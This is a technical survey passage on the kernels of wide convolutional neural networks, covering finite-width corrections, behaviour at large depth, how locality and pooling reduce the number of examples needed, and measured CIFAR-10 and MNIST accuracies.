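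For example, a ReLU network might have one convolutional layer of $n$ channels, circular padding, a flattened output, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases. If the input is a uniform, nonzero image, the patch is the same at every position, so each shared filter produces the same value everywhere in its channel. Given the filters, the output's variance $\nu$ is proportional to an average of $n$ independent terms $2\phi(g)^2$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the output's excess kurtosis is $15/n$, or 0.15 with 100 channels.

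In a locally connected network, the $d$ positions have separate filters, so the average contains $nd$ independent terms and the excess kurtosis is $15/(nd)$. Both networks have the same limit, but the one with shared filters needs $d$ times as many channels to get equally close to it on this image. The evenly lit image is an extreme case. With a single lit pixel, the active positions of a channel depend on different filter weights, so sharing makes no difference after one layer. Photographs fall between these two cases because many of their patches are similar.

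The same calculation shows why Monte Carlo estimates of the kernel converge more slowly with shared weights. With $M$ random networks of $n$ channels, the relative variance for an evenly lit image is $5/(Mn)$ with shared filters and $5/(Mnd)$ with separate ones. Novak and colleagues ran this test on 8 × 8 images, for which $d$ is 64.

*Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (Andreassen and Dyer, 2020) studies corrections to the neural tangent kernel. It predicts that the kernel's variance between random networks and its average change during training both shrink as $1/n$. The test loss then differs from the infinite-width prediction by order $1/n$ and can be higher or lower. The paper proves the underlying scaling rule for deep networks without nonlinearities and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, and conjectures it for the rest. For deep linear networks,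 the proof expands each convolution into a sum over filter positions. This turns the network into a finite sum of fully connected networks, 81 of them for two layers of 3 × 3 filters.

Andreassen and Dyer found that the expected rate of change of the tangent kernel at initialisation fell as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.96 and 1.08, for flattened networks, pooled networks and networks with skip connections. For the change over a whole training run on 20 handwritten digits, the fitted exponents ranged more widely, from 0.71 to 1.15. They also note that the $1/n$ law often appears only with far more than 32 channels.

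These corrections also grow with the number of layers. In the evenly lit example, each further ReLU layer multiplies $\nu$ by another independent factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$, so with $L$ hidden layers the excess kurtosis is

$$3\left[\left(1+\frac5n\right)^{L}-1\right].$$

With 100 channels, it rises from 0.15 for one layer to about 5 for 20 layers. With 10,000 channels and 20 layers, it is 0.03. The calculation shows that the number of channels has to be large compared with the number of layers, which is why the convergence theorems keep the number of layers fixed. The discussion of very deep kernels below assumes that the number of channels has already gone to infinity.

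### The large-depth fixed point

Each layer applies the same map to the covariances, so the kernel converges to a fixed point as layers are added. At the fixed point, every input has the same variance and every pair of different inputs has the same covariance. The vector $k_*$ of covariances with the training images is then the same for every new image, so the prediction is also the same.

How quickly this happens depends on the quantity

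$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,E[\phi'(u)^2],$$

where $u$ is a Gaussian with the variance that deep layers settle at. To first order, $\chi$ is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, describe three cases for S-shaped nonlinearities such as the hyperbolic tangent:

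| | Similarity of two different inputs | Approach to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase, $\chi<1$ | Tends to 1 | Exponential |
| Chaotic phase, $\chi>1$ | Tends to a value below 1 | Exponential |
| Critical line, $\chi=1$ | Tends to 1 | As a power of the depth |

In the ordered phase, the network shrinks differences until all inputs look the same. In the chaotic phase, it amplifies small differences until similar inputs are no more alike than unrelated ones. On the critical line between them, information about the input survives through many more layers. With $\chi=0.9$, a small deviation from the fixed point falls to 4 percent of its original size after 30 layers.

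For ReLU kernels, where the similarity always tends to 1, the usual choice of $\sigma_w^2=2$ without biases gives $\chi=1$, so the approach is slow.

A convolutional network has the same phases as a fully connected one because the filter fractions $v_\beta$ add up to one. Novak and colleagues mapped the validation accuracy of both kinds of kernel over a grid of weight and bias variances, with the error function as the activation. As depth increased, the region of good accuracy narrowed to a band around the critical line.

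The tangent kernel also degenerates. Hayou and colleagues prove that off the critical line, its value for two different inputs approaches a constant exponentially fast with depth, and they conclude that the kernel matrix becomes constant and training impossible. This conclusion follows in the ordered phase but not in the chaotic phase, because their bound doesn't cover the kernel's value for an input with itself. In the chaotic phase, the recursion multiplies that value by $\chi>1$ at every layer, so the diagonal of the matrix grows without limit while the other entries do not. Such a kernel can fit any training labels but predicts almost nothing about new images.

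On the critical line, the tangent kernel grows in proportion to the depth $L$. The kernel divided by $L$ approaches its limit at the much slower rate of $\log(L)/L$. In that limit, the kernel's value for two different inputs of equal length is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its value for an input with itself. Solving the recursion for large $L$ gives $\lambda=\tfrac14$ for ReLU and $\tfrac13$ for the hyperbolic tangent.

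In experiments with fully connected networks on handwritten digits, training with the tangent kernel worked at three layers for every choice of variances, but at 30 layers it worked only on the critical line. At 300 layers it failed for every choice, although ordinary gradient descent still trained the actual network on the critical line. For residual networks, the tangent kernel degenerates only polynomially with depth, whatever the variances.

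Hayou and colleagues extend the critical-line theorem to convolutional networks, assuming that the first layer's covariance between two images is the same for every pair of positions. This strong assumption holds for evenly lit images but not for photographs.

### Spatial Fourier modes

Without that assumption, the covariance varies from position to position, and each convolution smooths the variation. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) analysed this effect in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*. Near the fixed point, let $\varepsilon^l_{a,a'}$ be the deviation of a covariance between two images from its limiting value. One layer changes it to

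$$\varepsilon^{l+1}_{a,a'} = r\sum_\beta v_\beta\,\varepsilon^{l}_{a+\beta,\,a'+\beta},$$

where $r$ comes from the nonlinearity and equals $\chi$ when the limiting similarity is 1. The sum averages neighbouring entries with the same displacement $a'-a$. A Fourier mode, which is a wave that completes $k$ cycles around a ring of $d$ positions, keeps its shape under such averaging. For equal fractions and filters of size three, its height changes by the factor $r\rho_k$, with

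$$\rho_k = \frac{1+2\cos(2\pi k/d)}{3}.$$

On a ring of 32 positions, with $r=1$ as on the critical line, the modes decay as follows.

| Cycles around the ring | Factor per layer | Left after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.987 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.949 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.805 | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.333 | less than 0.0000001% |

Fine spatial detail disappears within a few layers, while the average over positions (the mode with $k=0$) decays only through $r$. For images, the factor is the product of one such factor per axis.

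The four-pixel example shows the damping. After two hidden layers, the expected products are about 0.125 at two positions and 0.089 at the other two, a gap of 0.036. A third layer changes them to 0.147 and 0.134, a gap of 0.013. The ratio of the gaps is 0.37, close to the $\tfrac13$ that the formula gives for waves on four positions.

This smoothing gradually removes the effect of locality from the flattened kernel. The surviving mode is the average of the equal-position covariances, which at the input is the dot product that the fully connected kernel depends on. In the four-pixel example, the flattened and fully connected similarities are 0.21 and 0.32 with one hidden layer, and 0.56 and 0.60 with three. The pooled kernel retains more, because it has one such average for each of the $d$ displacements.

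Unequal filter fractions slow the loss. If the centre of the filter has all the variance, positions never mix, so every $\rho_k$ equals 1 and all modes survive equally. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10,000 layers without skip connections or normalisation from a related initialisation, with a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros elsewhere. Training can then change the other filter weights, which is impossible with a fixed kernel.

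### Pooling and the condition number

Depth also affects how hard the regression is to solve. The condition number of a kernel matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The number of steps gradient descent needs is roughly proportional to the condition number, because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the smallest determines how slowly the last errors disappear. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) found that global average pooling multiplies the condition number of a deep kernel by about $d$, the number of pixels.

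The limiting tangent kernel on the critical line shows where this factor comes from. Scale the kernel so that its value is 1 for the same position in the same image, and $\lambda$ for any other pair of positions, whether in one image or two. With $N$ training images, the flattened matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $\lambda$ elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is $1-\lambda$, its largest is $1-\lambda+N\lambda$, and the condition number is

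$$1+\frac{\lambda N}{1-\lambda}.$$

Pooling averages over all $d^2$ pairs of positions. For two different images the result is still $\lambda$. For an image with itself, only $d$ of the pairs have the value 1, so the average is $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/d$. The smallest eigenvalue falls to $(1-\lambda)/d$, and the condition number becomes

$$1+\frac{\lambda N d}{1-\lambda}.$$

With 1,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels and $\lambda=\tfrac13$, it rises from 501 to 512,001.

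The factor of $d$ assumes that positions in the same image are no more alike than positions in different images, which is true only in the deep limit. In a shallower network, patches from the same photograph are usually more alike than patches from different photographs, so each image stands out more from the rest and the penalty is smaller. A high condition number also slows fitting but does not necessarily make predictions worse, and Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz found that pooled networks often generalised better than flattened ones.

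## Which functions can each kernel learn from few examples?

Kernel regression can learn a function from few examples if the prior gives that function a large variance, and cannot learn it at all if the variance is zero. The kernel's eigenvalues measure these variances. In a fully connected kernel, the eigenvalues depend on how many pixels interact. In a convolutional kernel, they also depend on how far apart those pixels are and, with pooling, on whether the function changes when the image shifts.

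### Eigenvalues as prior variances

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A function $\psi$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if

$$E_{x'}\bigl[k(x,x')\,\psi(x')\bigr]=\lambda\,\psi(x).$$

We can choose eigenfunctions that are uncorrelated with one another and have mean square 1. The kernel is then a sum over them, and so is a random function from the Gaussian process:

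$$k(x,x')=\sum_j\lambda_j\,\psi_j(x)\psi_j(x'),\qquad f(x)=\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,g_j\,\psi_j(x),$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is therefore the prior variance of the coefficient on $\psi_j$. The eigenvalues add up to the average of $k(x,x)$, so for a fixed average variance, more for some functions means less for others.

Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, explain what this means for regression in high dimensions. If the target is $\sum_j c_j\psi_j$, then regression on $N$ examples gives a prediction close to

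$$\sum_j \frac{N\lambda_j}{N\lambda_j+\lambda_{\text{eff}}}\;c_j\,\psi_j(x),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\sigma_\epsilon^2+\sum_{j>m}\lambda_j .$$

Here the eigenvalues are in decreasing order, and the sum in $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ runs over those too small to learn from $N$ examples. Regression shrinks every coefficient of the target. If $N\lambda_j$ is ten times $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, the prediction contains 91 percent of the coefficient, and if it is a tenth of $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, 9 percent. The small eigenvalues act like extra noise, which raises the effective noise variance above $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. In this setting, test error is lowest with $\sigma_\epsilon^2=0$ in the formula, which makes the prediction fit the training data exactly.

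If $M$ eigenfunctions share a fixed amount of variance equally, each has an eigenvalue proportional to $1/M$, and learning them takes on the order of $M$ examples. The eigenvalues also control training time because, as *Eigenspace Restructuring* derives, gradient descent reduces the error along each eigenfunction exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue.

### The fully connected kernel and rotations

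Misiakiewicz and Mei study one-dimensional images of $d$ pixels, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The eigenfunctions of a fully connected kernel are then products of distinct pixels, such as $x_1x_2x_5$. Reordering the pixels doesn't change the kernel, so all products of $k$ pixels have the same eigenvalue. There are about $d^k/k!$ such products, so by the counting rule, learning a polynomial of degree $k$ takes on the order of $d^k$ examples.

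The precise theorem, from earlier work, applies in the limit of large $d$. If $N$ is well above $d^s$ and well below $d^{s+1}$, regression recovers the part of the target with degree at most $s$ and none of the rest. This holds whether the target depends on neighbouring pixels or distant ones. For example, 1,024 pixels form 523,776 pairs, and the kernel has to learn about all of them to find the few that matter.

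*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) derives a lower bound from symmetry instead of eigenvalues. It constructs a task for which a fully connected network needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples but a convolutional one needs only a constant number. The bound applies to rotation-equivariant learners, whose predictions stay the same when the same rotation of pixel space is applied to all training and test inputs. Fully connected kernels of any depth are rotation-equivariant because they depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights are too, because a rotation doesn't change the distribution of those weights.

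To see where $d^2$ comes from, suppose the label indicates whether the first half of the pixels has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Rotating the inputs turns this into a comparison between two other perpendicular subspaces, each of dimension $d/2$. If the pixels are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, a rotation doesn't change the input distribution, so a rotation-equivariant learner is equally accurate on all these tasks. To do well on the original task, it must therefore be able to identify an arbitrary subspace of dimension $d/2$. Specifying such a subspace takes $d^2/4$ numbers, and each label provides only one bit.

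In a convolutional network with filters of size one, a squared activation and a separate average over each half of the image, only two readout weights distinguish the possible answers, so the number of examples the network needs doesn't grow with $d$. However, the task suits this architecture unusually well, and we can't infer from the bound how large the gap is on photographs.

### What locality saves

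Misiakiewicz and Mei next take a convolutional network with one hidden layer, filters of $q$ pixels and circular padding. The eigenfunctions of its flattened kernel are again products of pixels. For a set $S$ of $k$ pixels, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_S=\frac{r(S)\,\xi_k}{d},$$

where $r(S)$ is the number of patches that contain all the pixels in $S$, and $\xi_k$ is the eigenvalue of a degree-$k$ product under the fully connected kernel on a single patch. If no patch contains them all, the eigenvalue is zero, as the additive form of the prior implies. With $d=30$ and $q=10$, the functions that the kernel can represent form a space of 15,361 dimensions, compared with just over a billion for all functions of 30 such pixels.

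In each remaining product of $k$ pixels, the first pixel can be any of $d$, and the other $k-1$ come from the next $q-1$ positions. The number of these products therefore grows as $dq^{k-1}$, which is smaller than $d^k$ by a factor of order $(d/q)^{k-1}$. Locality doesn't reduce the count for linear functions, where $k=1$, but the reduction grows with the degree $k$.

The corresponding theorem assumes that the target is a sum of functions of single patches and that the patch size $q$ grows at least as fast as some power of the image size $d$ but never exceeds $d/2$. The kernel on patches must also have large enough eigenvalues at the relevant degrees. If $N$ lies between $dq^{s-1}$ and $dq^s$, regression learns everything below degree $s$ and nothing above it. At degree $s$, it first learns products of pixels that are close together, because more patches contain them. With $q=10$, nine patches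 contain a given pair of adjacent pixels, but only one contains a given pair nine places apart.

These savings don't require shared weights, since a locally connected network has the same flattened kernel.

### What pooling saves

*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) isolates the effect of pooling by using filters as large as the image. The kernel is then a fully connected kernel averaged over circular shifts, and the target is also invariant to these shifts. Pooling combines the $d$ shifted copies of each product into one invariant eigenfunction and sets the eigenvalues of all other combinations to zero. This leaves about $d^{k-1}$ eigenfunctions of degree $k$, so invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of $d$.

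Mei and colleagues prove this for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere or on the corners of a cube. For circular shifts on the sphere, the proof requires a sufficiently smooth activation function, along with other technical conditions. For other groups of transformations, it requires a polynomial activation.

The saving depends on how much the symmetry reduces the number of polynomials, not on how many transformations it contains. For a square image shifted only horizontally, the saving is a factor of $\sqrt d$. Mei and colleagues also consider signals made of $d$ waves. These signals can shift by any fraction of their length, so the group of shifts is infinite, but the saving is still only a factor of $d$.

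Averaging a fully connected kernel's predictions over shifts after training doesn't produce this saving. If there are enough examples to learn an invariant target up to degree 2 but not degree 3, the prediction is already close to the target's quadratic part, which averaging leaves unchanged. The prediction contains no cubic part that averaging could recover. Adding all the shifted copies to the training data does help, because it is equivalent to pooling, as explained earlier.

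Small filters and global average pooling each reduce the number of examples needed, and a kernel that uses both gets both reductions. Misiakiewicz and Mei prove that such a kernel, with filters of size $q$, learns an invariant, patch-based polynomial of degree $k$ from on the order of $q^{k-1}$ examples, regardless of image size.

Average pooling over a window of $\omega$ positions gives an intermediate result. Take a product of pixels and its $d$ shifted copies, and combine them with weights that complete $j$ cycles around the image. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of this combination by

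$$\kappa_j=1+2\sum_{r=1}^{\omega-1}\left(1-\frac r\omega\right)\cos\frac{2\pi jr}{d}.$$

The factor is $\omega$ for the invariant combination, where $j=0$, and the $d$ factors average to 1, so local pooling moves variance from functions that change rapidly under shifts to functions that change slowly. The predicted number of examples for an invariant polynomial is $dq^{k-1}/\omega$. Misiakiewicz and Mei prove this rate for a simplified kernel whose pooling windows don't overlap. They use this simplification because overlapping windows make the eigenvalues of different degrees harder to separate.

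Networks often follow pooling with downsampling, which keeps only every $\Delta$-th position. Misiakiewicz and Mei show that when $\Delta$ equals the window size, downsampling leaves the eigenvalues of shift-invariant functions unchanged in a one-layer kernel. In their simulations, the test error on invariant targets was almost identical with and without downsampling.

### A comparison with 30 pixels

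Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the predictions with $d=30$, $q=10$, $\omega=5$ and no noise. Their main target was the invariant cubic polynomial

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{30}}\sum_{i} x_i\,x_{i+1}\,x_{i+2}.$$

The third column of the table gives the theoretical scale for this target. The last column gives a finer estimate, the total variance the kernel assigns to cubic functions divided by this target's eigenvalue.

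| Kernel | Examples for degree $k$ | Scale for $k=3$ | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $d^k$ | 27,000 | 4,060 |
| Flattened | $dq^{k-1}$ | 3,000 | 450 |
| Whole-image filters with global pooling | $d^{k-1}$ | 900 | 136 |
| Local pooling | $dq^{k-1}/\omega$ | 600 | 90 |
| Global pooling | $q^{k-1}$ | 100 | 15 |

The finer estimates are lower partly because powers such as $d^3$ count every ordering of the same three pixels. For the kernels with small filters, the target's pixels are also adjacent, and eight different patches contain each triple. Both columns rank the kernels in the same order, as did the simulations. In further tests with a degree-four polynomial, all the kernels learned from far fewer examples than the powers predict. Misiakiewicz and Mei attribute this to the small dimensions of the experiment.

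Alternating the signs of the 30 terms gives a second target that is just as local but not invariant. The fully connected and flattened kernels learned it as fast as the first target. Both kernels with global pooling had errors no better than predicting zero everywhere. Local pooling did worse than on the invariant target, as the formula predicts. Alternating signs give $\kappa_{15}=0.2$, which raises the predicted scale from 600 examples to 15,000, five times the number for the flattened kernel.

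### Learning curves with a fixed image size

In the theorems above, the image size grows with the number of examples. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* shows how fast the error falls with the number of examples when the image size is fixed and the targets are random draws from a one-layer convolutional kernel.

Let $t$ be the filter size of the kernel that generates the target, and $s$ the filter size of the kernel used for regression. A number $\alpha_t$ describes how smooth the target is. When two patches are a small distance $h$ apart, the generating kernel contains a non-smooth term proportional to $h^{\alpha_t}$, and a larger exponent means smoother functions. For ReLU networks, the exponent is 3 for the NNGP kernel and 1 for the tangent kernel. If $s\ge t$, and the target isn't too smooth for the regression kernel, the error falls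 as

$$\text{error}\sim N^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha_t}{s}.$$

The size of the image doesn't appear in the exponent. The derivation assumes that $N$ examples are enough to learn the $N$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, which leaves the rest of the target as error. For uniform data and a kernel that depends only on differences between patches, the eigenfunctions are waves on a patch of $s$ pixels. The first $N$ of them have frequencies up to about $N^{1/s}$. When $s=t$, the target's squared coefficient at frequency $\nu$ falls as $\nu^{-(\alpha_t+s)}$, and the remaining error is therefore

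$$\int_{N^{1/s}}^{\infty}\nu^{s-1}\,\nu^{-(\alpha_t+s)}\,d\nu\;\sim\;N^{-\alpha_t/s}.$$

If the filter is larger than the target requires, the exponent is lower, because the kernel depends on every pixel in the patch, including the irrelevant ones. A filter that is too small is worse, because some interactions in the target then have zero prior variance and the error levels off above zero however many examples there are.

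With $\alpha_t=1$, halving the error takes $2^s$ times as many examples. That is 8 times as many for filters of three pixels and 512 times as many for a fully connected kernel on nine pixels.

On an invariant target, pooling reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches, because the flattened kernel has to learn the same function separately at each position. This agrees with the theorems of Misiakiewicz and Mei, where pooling also saves a factor of $d$. For a fixed image size, this factor is constant, so pooling shifts the learning curve without changing its exponent. The factor can still be large, since a 32 × 32 pixel image has 1,024 positions. The claim that locality matters and invariance doesn't therefore applies only to the exponent.

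The step from eigenvalues to error relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. But in simulations with images of nine pixels, the predicted slopes matched the measured ones from a few hundred examples onwards. They also matched for data on a sphere and for the tangent kernels of one-layer networks, which the theorem's assumptions don't cover. A second calculation, with a noise term that shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows, gives a lower exponent that also depends on $s$ and not on the size of the image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) repeats the main result and restricts it to compositional data, meaning targets built from local parts.

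Misiakiewicz and Mei also prove an upper bound for a fixed image size. For the flattened kernel, the error is at most of order

$$\left(\frac dN\right)^{\frac{ab}{ab+1}},$$

where $a$ describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the patch kernel decay and $b$ how smooth the target is relative to that kernel. Neither depends on the size of the image. With global pooling, the $d$ in the numerator becomes 1. For targets whose values change at a bounded rate, this gives an exponent of order $1/q$, compared with $1/d$ for a fully connected kernel.

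### What depth adds

With a second convolutional layer, the flattened kernel can also learn products of pixels from two different patches, if the patches are close enough for one second-layer filter to combine them. Misiakiewicz and Mei sketch this case, using a squared dot product in the second layer. The space of functions still grows only linearly with image size. But one layer needs fewer examples for a target that fits inside single patches, because the deeper kernel also spreads its variance over pairs of patches.

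Pooling after the first layer makes the prior less sensitive to the distance between two interacting patches, and pooling after the second makes it less sensitive to the pair's position in the image. Misiakiewicz and Mei also cite a finding from *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) that a low-degree polynomial can replace the nonlinearity in the top layer of a two-layer kernel without changing its performance. This suggests that interactions among a few patches may be enough.

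For deeper networks, *Eigenspace Restructuring* gives the number of examples needed to learn a function as a power of $d$. The theory assumes that the stride equals the filter size, so patches don't overlap and the network forms a tree, with patches as the leaves and the output as the root. An eigenfunction with learning index $I$ has an eigenvalue of order $d^{-I}$. In regular networks of this kind, about $d^{I}$ eigenfunctions have eigenvalues of that order, so learning them takes on the order of $d^{I}$ examples.

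The learning index is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. If a first-layer patch has $d^\alpha$ pixels, each degree of the polynomial adds $\alpha$ to the frequency index. The spatial index depends on the smallest part of the tree that connects the patches involved to the output. If a unit in this subtree combines $d^\beta$ units from the layer below, each of the subtree's connections into that unit adds $\beta$ to the spatial index, except that connections into the first layer add nothing.

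In a network with two convolutional layers, each with filters of size $d^{1/2}$, the product of two pixels in the same patch has frequency index $2\times\tfrac12=1$ and spatial index $\tfrac12$, for a total of 1.5. If the pixels are in different patches, the spatial index is 1 and the total is 2. With four layers and filters of size $d^{1/4}$, the same rules give the last column below.

| Target | Fully connected | Two layers | Four layers |
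|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two pixels in one patch | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Product of two distant pixels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Degree-four polynomial within one patch | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Product of four distant pixels | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For $d=256$, the first row corresponds to 65,536, 4,096 and 1,024 examples. Compared with the fully connected kernel, the deep kernels learn local functions much faster and distant pairs at the same rate. They have no advantage on high-degree interactions between distant pixels.

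The theory ignores constant factors. It also excludes the ReLU, because the activation must have mean zero and a kernel whose power series includes every odd power. The patches create artificial borders, so adjacent pixels can count as distant if a border separates them.

Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, do treat ReLU networks, with overlapping patches and circular padding. They scale each pixel's vector of colour values to length 1 and take those vectors to be uniform on a sphere. For flattened networks, the eigenfunctions are products of waves on these spheres, one for each pixel. Pooling replaces the products by sums over their shifted copies. Geifman and colleagues then bound the eigenvalues using simpler kernels that multiply together one factor per pixel. If the power series of such a kernel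 has coefficients that fall as $n^{-\nu}$ in each pixel's dot product, the eigenvalue for frequencies $k_i$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i:\,k_i>0} k_i^{-(\zeta+2\nu-3)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the number of colour channels. A high frequency here means that the function's value changes rapidly as a pixel's colour changes, and has nothing to do with fine detail within an image. With three colours, doubling a high frequency in one pixel divides the eigenvalue by $4^\nu$, whatever the size of the image. We can apply the same formula to a fully connected kernel by treating a whole 32 × 32 colour image as one pixel with 3,072 channels. The exponent is then $3{,}069+2\nu$, so at very high frequencies the eigenvalues fall far more steeply.

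The bounds also contain a factor that depends on the architecture. For the flattened and pooled kernels, this factor is large when the pixels involved are close together and very small when they are far apart. Geifman and colleagues conclude that convolutional kernels still favour low frequencies overall, but can learn rapidly varying functions of a few nearby pixels much faster than fully connected kernels.

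### From uniform inputs to photographs

Most of these theorems assume that pixels or patches are independent and that every direction in pixel space has the same variance. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are similar and most of the variance lies in smooth, large-scale patterns. Products of pixels are therefore generally not eigenfunctions, and the number of pixels overstates the number of directions in which images vary substantially. Taken literally, the fully connected theorem implies that the kernel can learn only linear functions from 50,000 images with 3,072 input values each, because 50,000 is far below $3{,}072^2$. The limit may be less strict for photographs if their effective dimension is lower.

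Mei and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits. They shifted every training and test image randomly, with circular boundaries, which made the labels exactly invariant to shifts. They also kept only the $T$ strongest Fourier components of the images, varying $T$ from 20 to 784. A kernel averaged over all shifts needed far fewer examples than the fully connected kernel to reach the same classification error. This reduction grew roughly in proportion to $T$ at first and then levelled off, as they expected if weak components contribute little to the effective dimension. The experiment supports the theory's account of invariance, but the images were altered to have the required symmetry, and the filters covered the whole image.

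*Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* reports that locally connected kernels with smaller filters also had steeper learning curves on CIFAR-10. This matches the predicted direction but does not test the formula $\beta=\alpha_t/s$, because nobody knows the smoothness or the filter size of the function that assigns labels to photographs.

The high-dimensional theorem of Misiakiewicz and Mei requires the patch size to grow with the image, but convolutional networks often use 3 × 3 filters at every image size. *Eigenspace Restructuring* notes that clear gaps between groups of eigenvalues appear only when $d$ is large, so at practical sizes learning should progress more gradually from one degree to the next. Misiakiewicz and Mei name unequal variances in the data as an important open question. They point to evidence that whitening the patches,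 which removes the correlations between pixels and equalises their variances, greatly improves convolutional kernels on images.

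## How accurate are convolutional kernels on images compared with fully connected ones?

On CIFAR-10, convolutional kernels classify images much more accurately than fully connected ones, and pooling accounts for more of the difference than locality does. Without special image preparation, the best NNGP kernels reach an accuracy of about 60 percent for a fully connected network, 67 percent for a flattened convolutional one and 78.5 percent for a pooled one. Later work raised the record for a fixed kernel to 91.2 percent by pooling between layers, whitening the images and training on altered copies of them.

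### Three kernels under the same conditions

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) computed all three kernels for ReLU networks and trained them on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their fully connected network had three hidden layers, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 3 × 3 filters. In some tests, they also whitened the images, or added mirrored copies and copies shifted by up to four pixels.

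The table gives their test accuracies in percent. The last row, from *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020), is for a Myrtle-type network, which pools between layers.

| Kernel | Training images | NNGP | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Standard | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Fully connected | Whitened | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Fully connected | Whitened, augmented | 62.4 | 61.5 |
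| Flattened | Standard | 66.7 | 66.8 |
| Flattened | Whitened | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Flattened | Whitened, augmented | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Pooled | Standard | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Pooled | Whitened | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Pooled | Whitened, augmented | 84.8 | 83.7 |
| Myrtle (Gaussian version) | Whitened, mirrored copies | 89.8 | – |

Earlier papers had reported slightly higher NNGP accuracies of 59.9, 67.1 and 78.5 percent on standard images. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about half a percentage point or less, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be sampling noise.

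On standard images, the flattened convolutional NNGP kernel is about 8 points more accurate than the fully connected one, and pooling adds another 11. Whitening widens these gaps, adding about 1 point to the fully connected kernel, 3 to the flattened one and 5.5 to the pooled one.

### What locality adds

The flattened network is deeper than the fully connected one, which could explain part of its advantage. Arora and colleagues tested flattened tangent kernels at several depths and obtained 65.5 percent accuracy with three convolutional layers, compared with 58.3 percent for the fully connected tangent kernel with three hidden layers in the table. Most of the gain remains at equal depth, although Arora and colleagues used slightly more training images. Depth made little difference to their flattened kernels, which scored 64.5 percent with two convolutional layers, 66.0 with five and 64.1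 with twenty.

Very shallow convolutional kernels do worse than deep ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* compares tangent kernels on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as planes and cars. Shallow convolutional and shallow fully connected kernels had the highest errors, and deep hierarchical convolutional kernels had the lowest for every pair tested. The high errors of the shallow convolutional kernels fit the additive form of the one-layer prior, which cannot represent interactions between distant parts of an image.

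Locality also helps on the MNIST digits, where there is less room for improvement. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested three flattened NNGP kernels on the 10,000 test images. The error was 1.03 percent for a plain convolutional kernel, 0.93 percent for one with skip connections, and 0.84 percent for one based on a 32-layer residual network. The best fully connected NNGP kernel had an error of 1.21 percent.

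The residual kernel set a record at the time for Gaussian processes without a trained network inside the kernel. Its advantage did not come from more tuning. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues copied its architecture from an existing network without tuning it, and tried 27 random settings for each of the other two convolutional kernels, compared with about 250 for the fully connected kernel. Shankar and colleagues later reached 99.5 percent accuracy on MNIST with a five-layer Myrtle kernel.

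### How much pooling is best?

In 2019, Arora and colleagues used an exact algorithm to raise the highest kernel accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset from 67 percent, with a flattened kernel, to 77.4 percent, with a pooled tangent kernel of ten convolutional layers. They reported that finite networks of the same design were still 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate.

The paper summarises the benefit of pooling as 8 to 10 points for both kernels and trained networks, but its kernel results vary more than that. Pooling added 6 points with two convolutional layers, 10 with three and 13 with twenty. With only 2,000 training images, it added 8 to 10 points.

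Li and colleagues then varied $c$, the maximum number of pixels each image can shift in the local average pooling described earlier. The table gives test accuracies for their eight-layer NNGP kernels, without mirrored copies. Fashion-MNIST is a set of 28 × 28 grey images of clothing in ten classes.

| Largest shift $c$ | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flattened) | 65.5 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
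| 8 | 79.8 | 93.4 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 93.1 |
| 16 | 80.8 | 92.6 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 92.1 |
| Global pooling | 77.9 | 92.0 |

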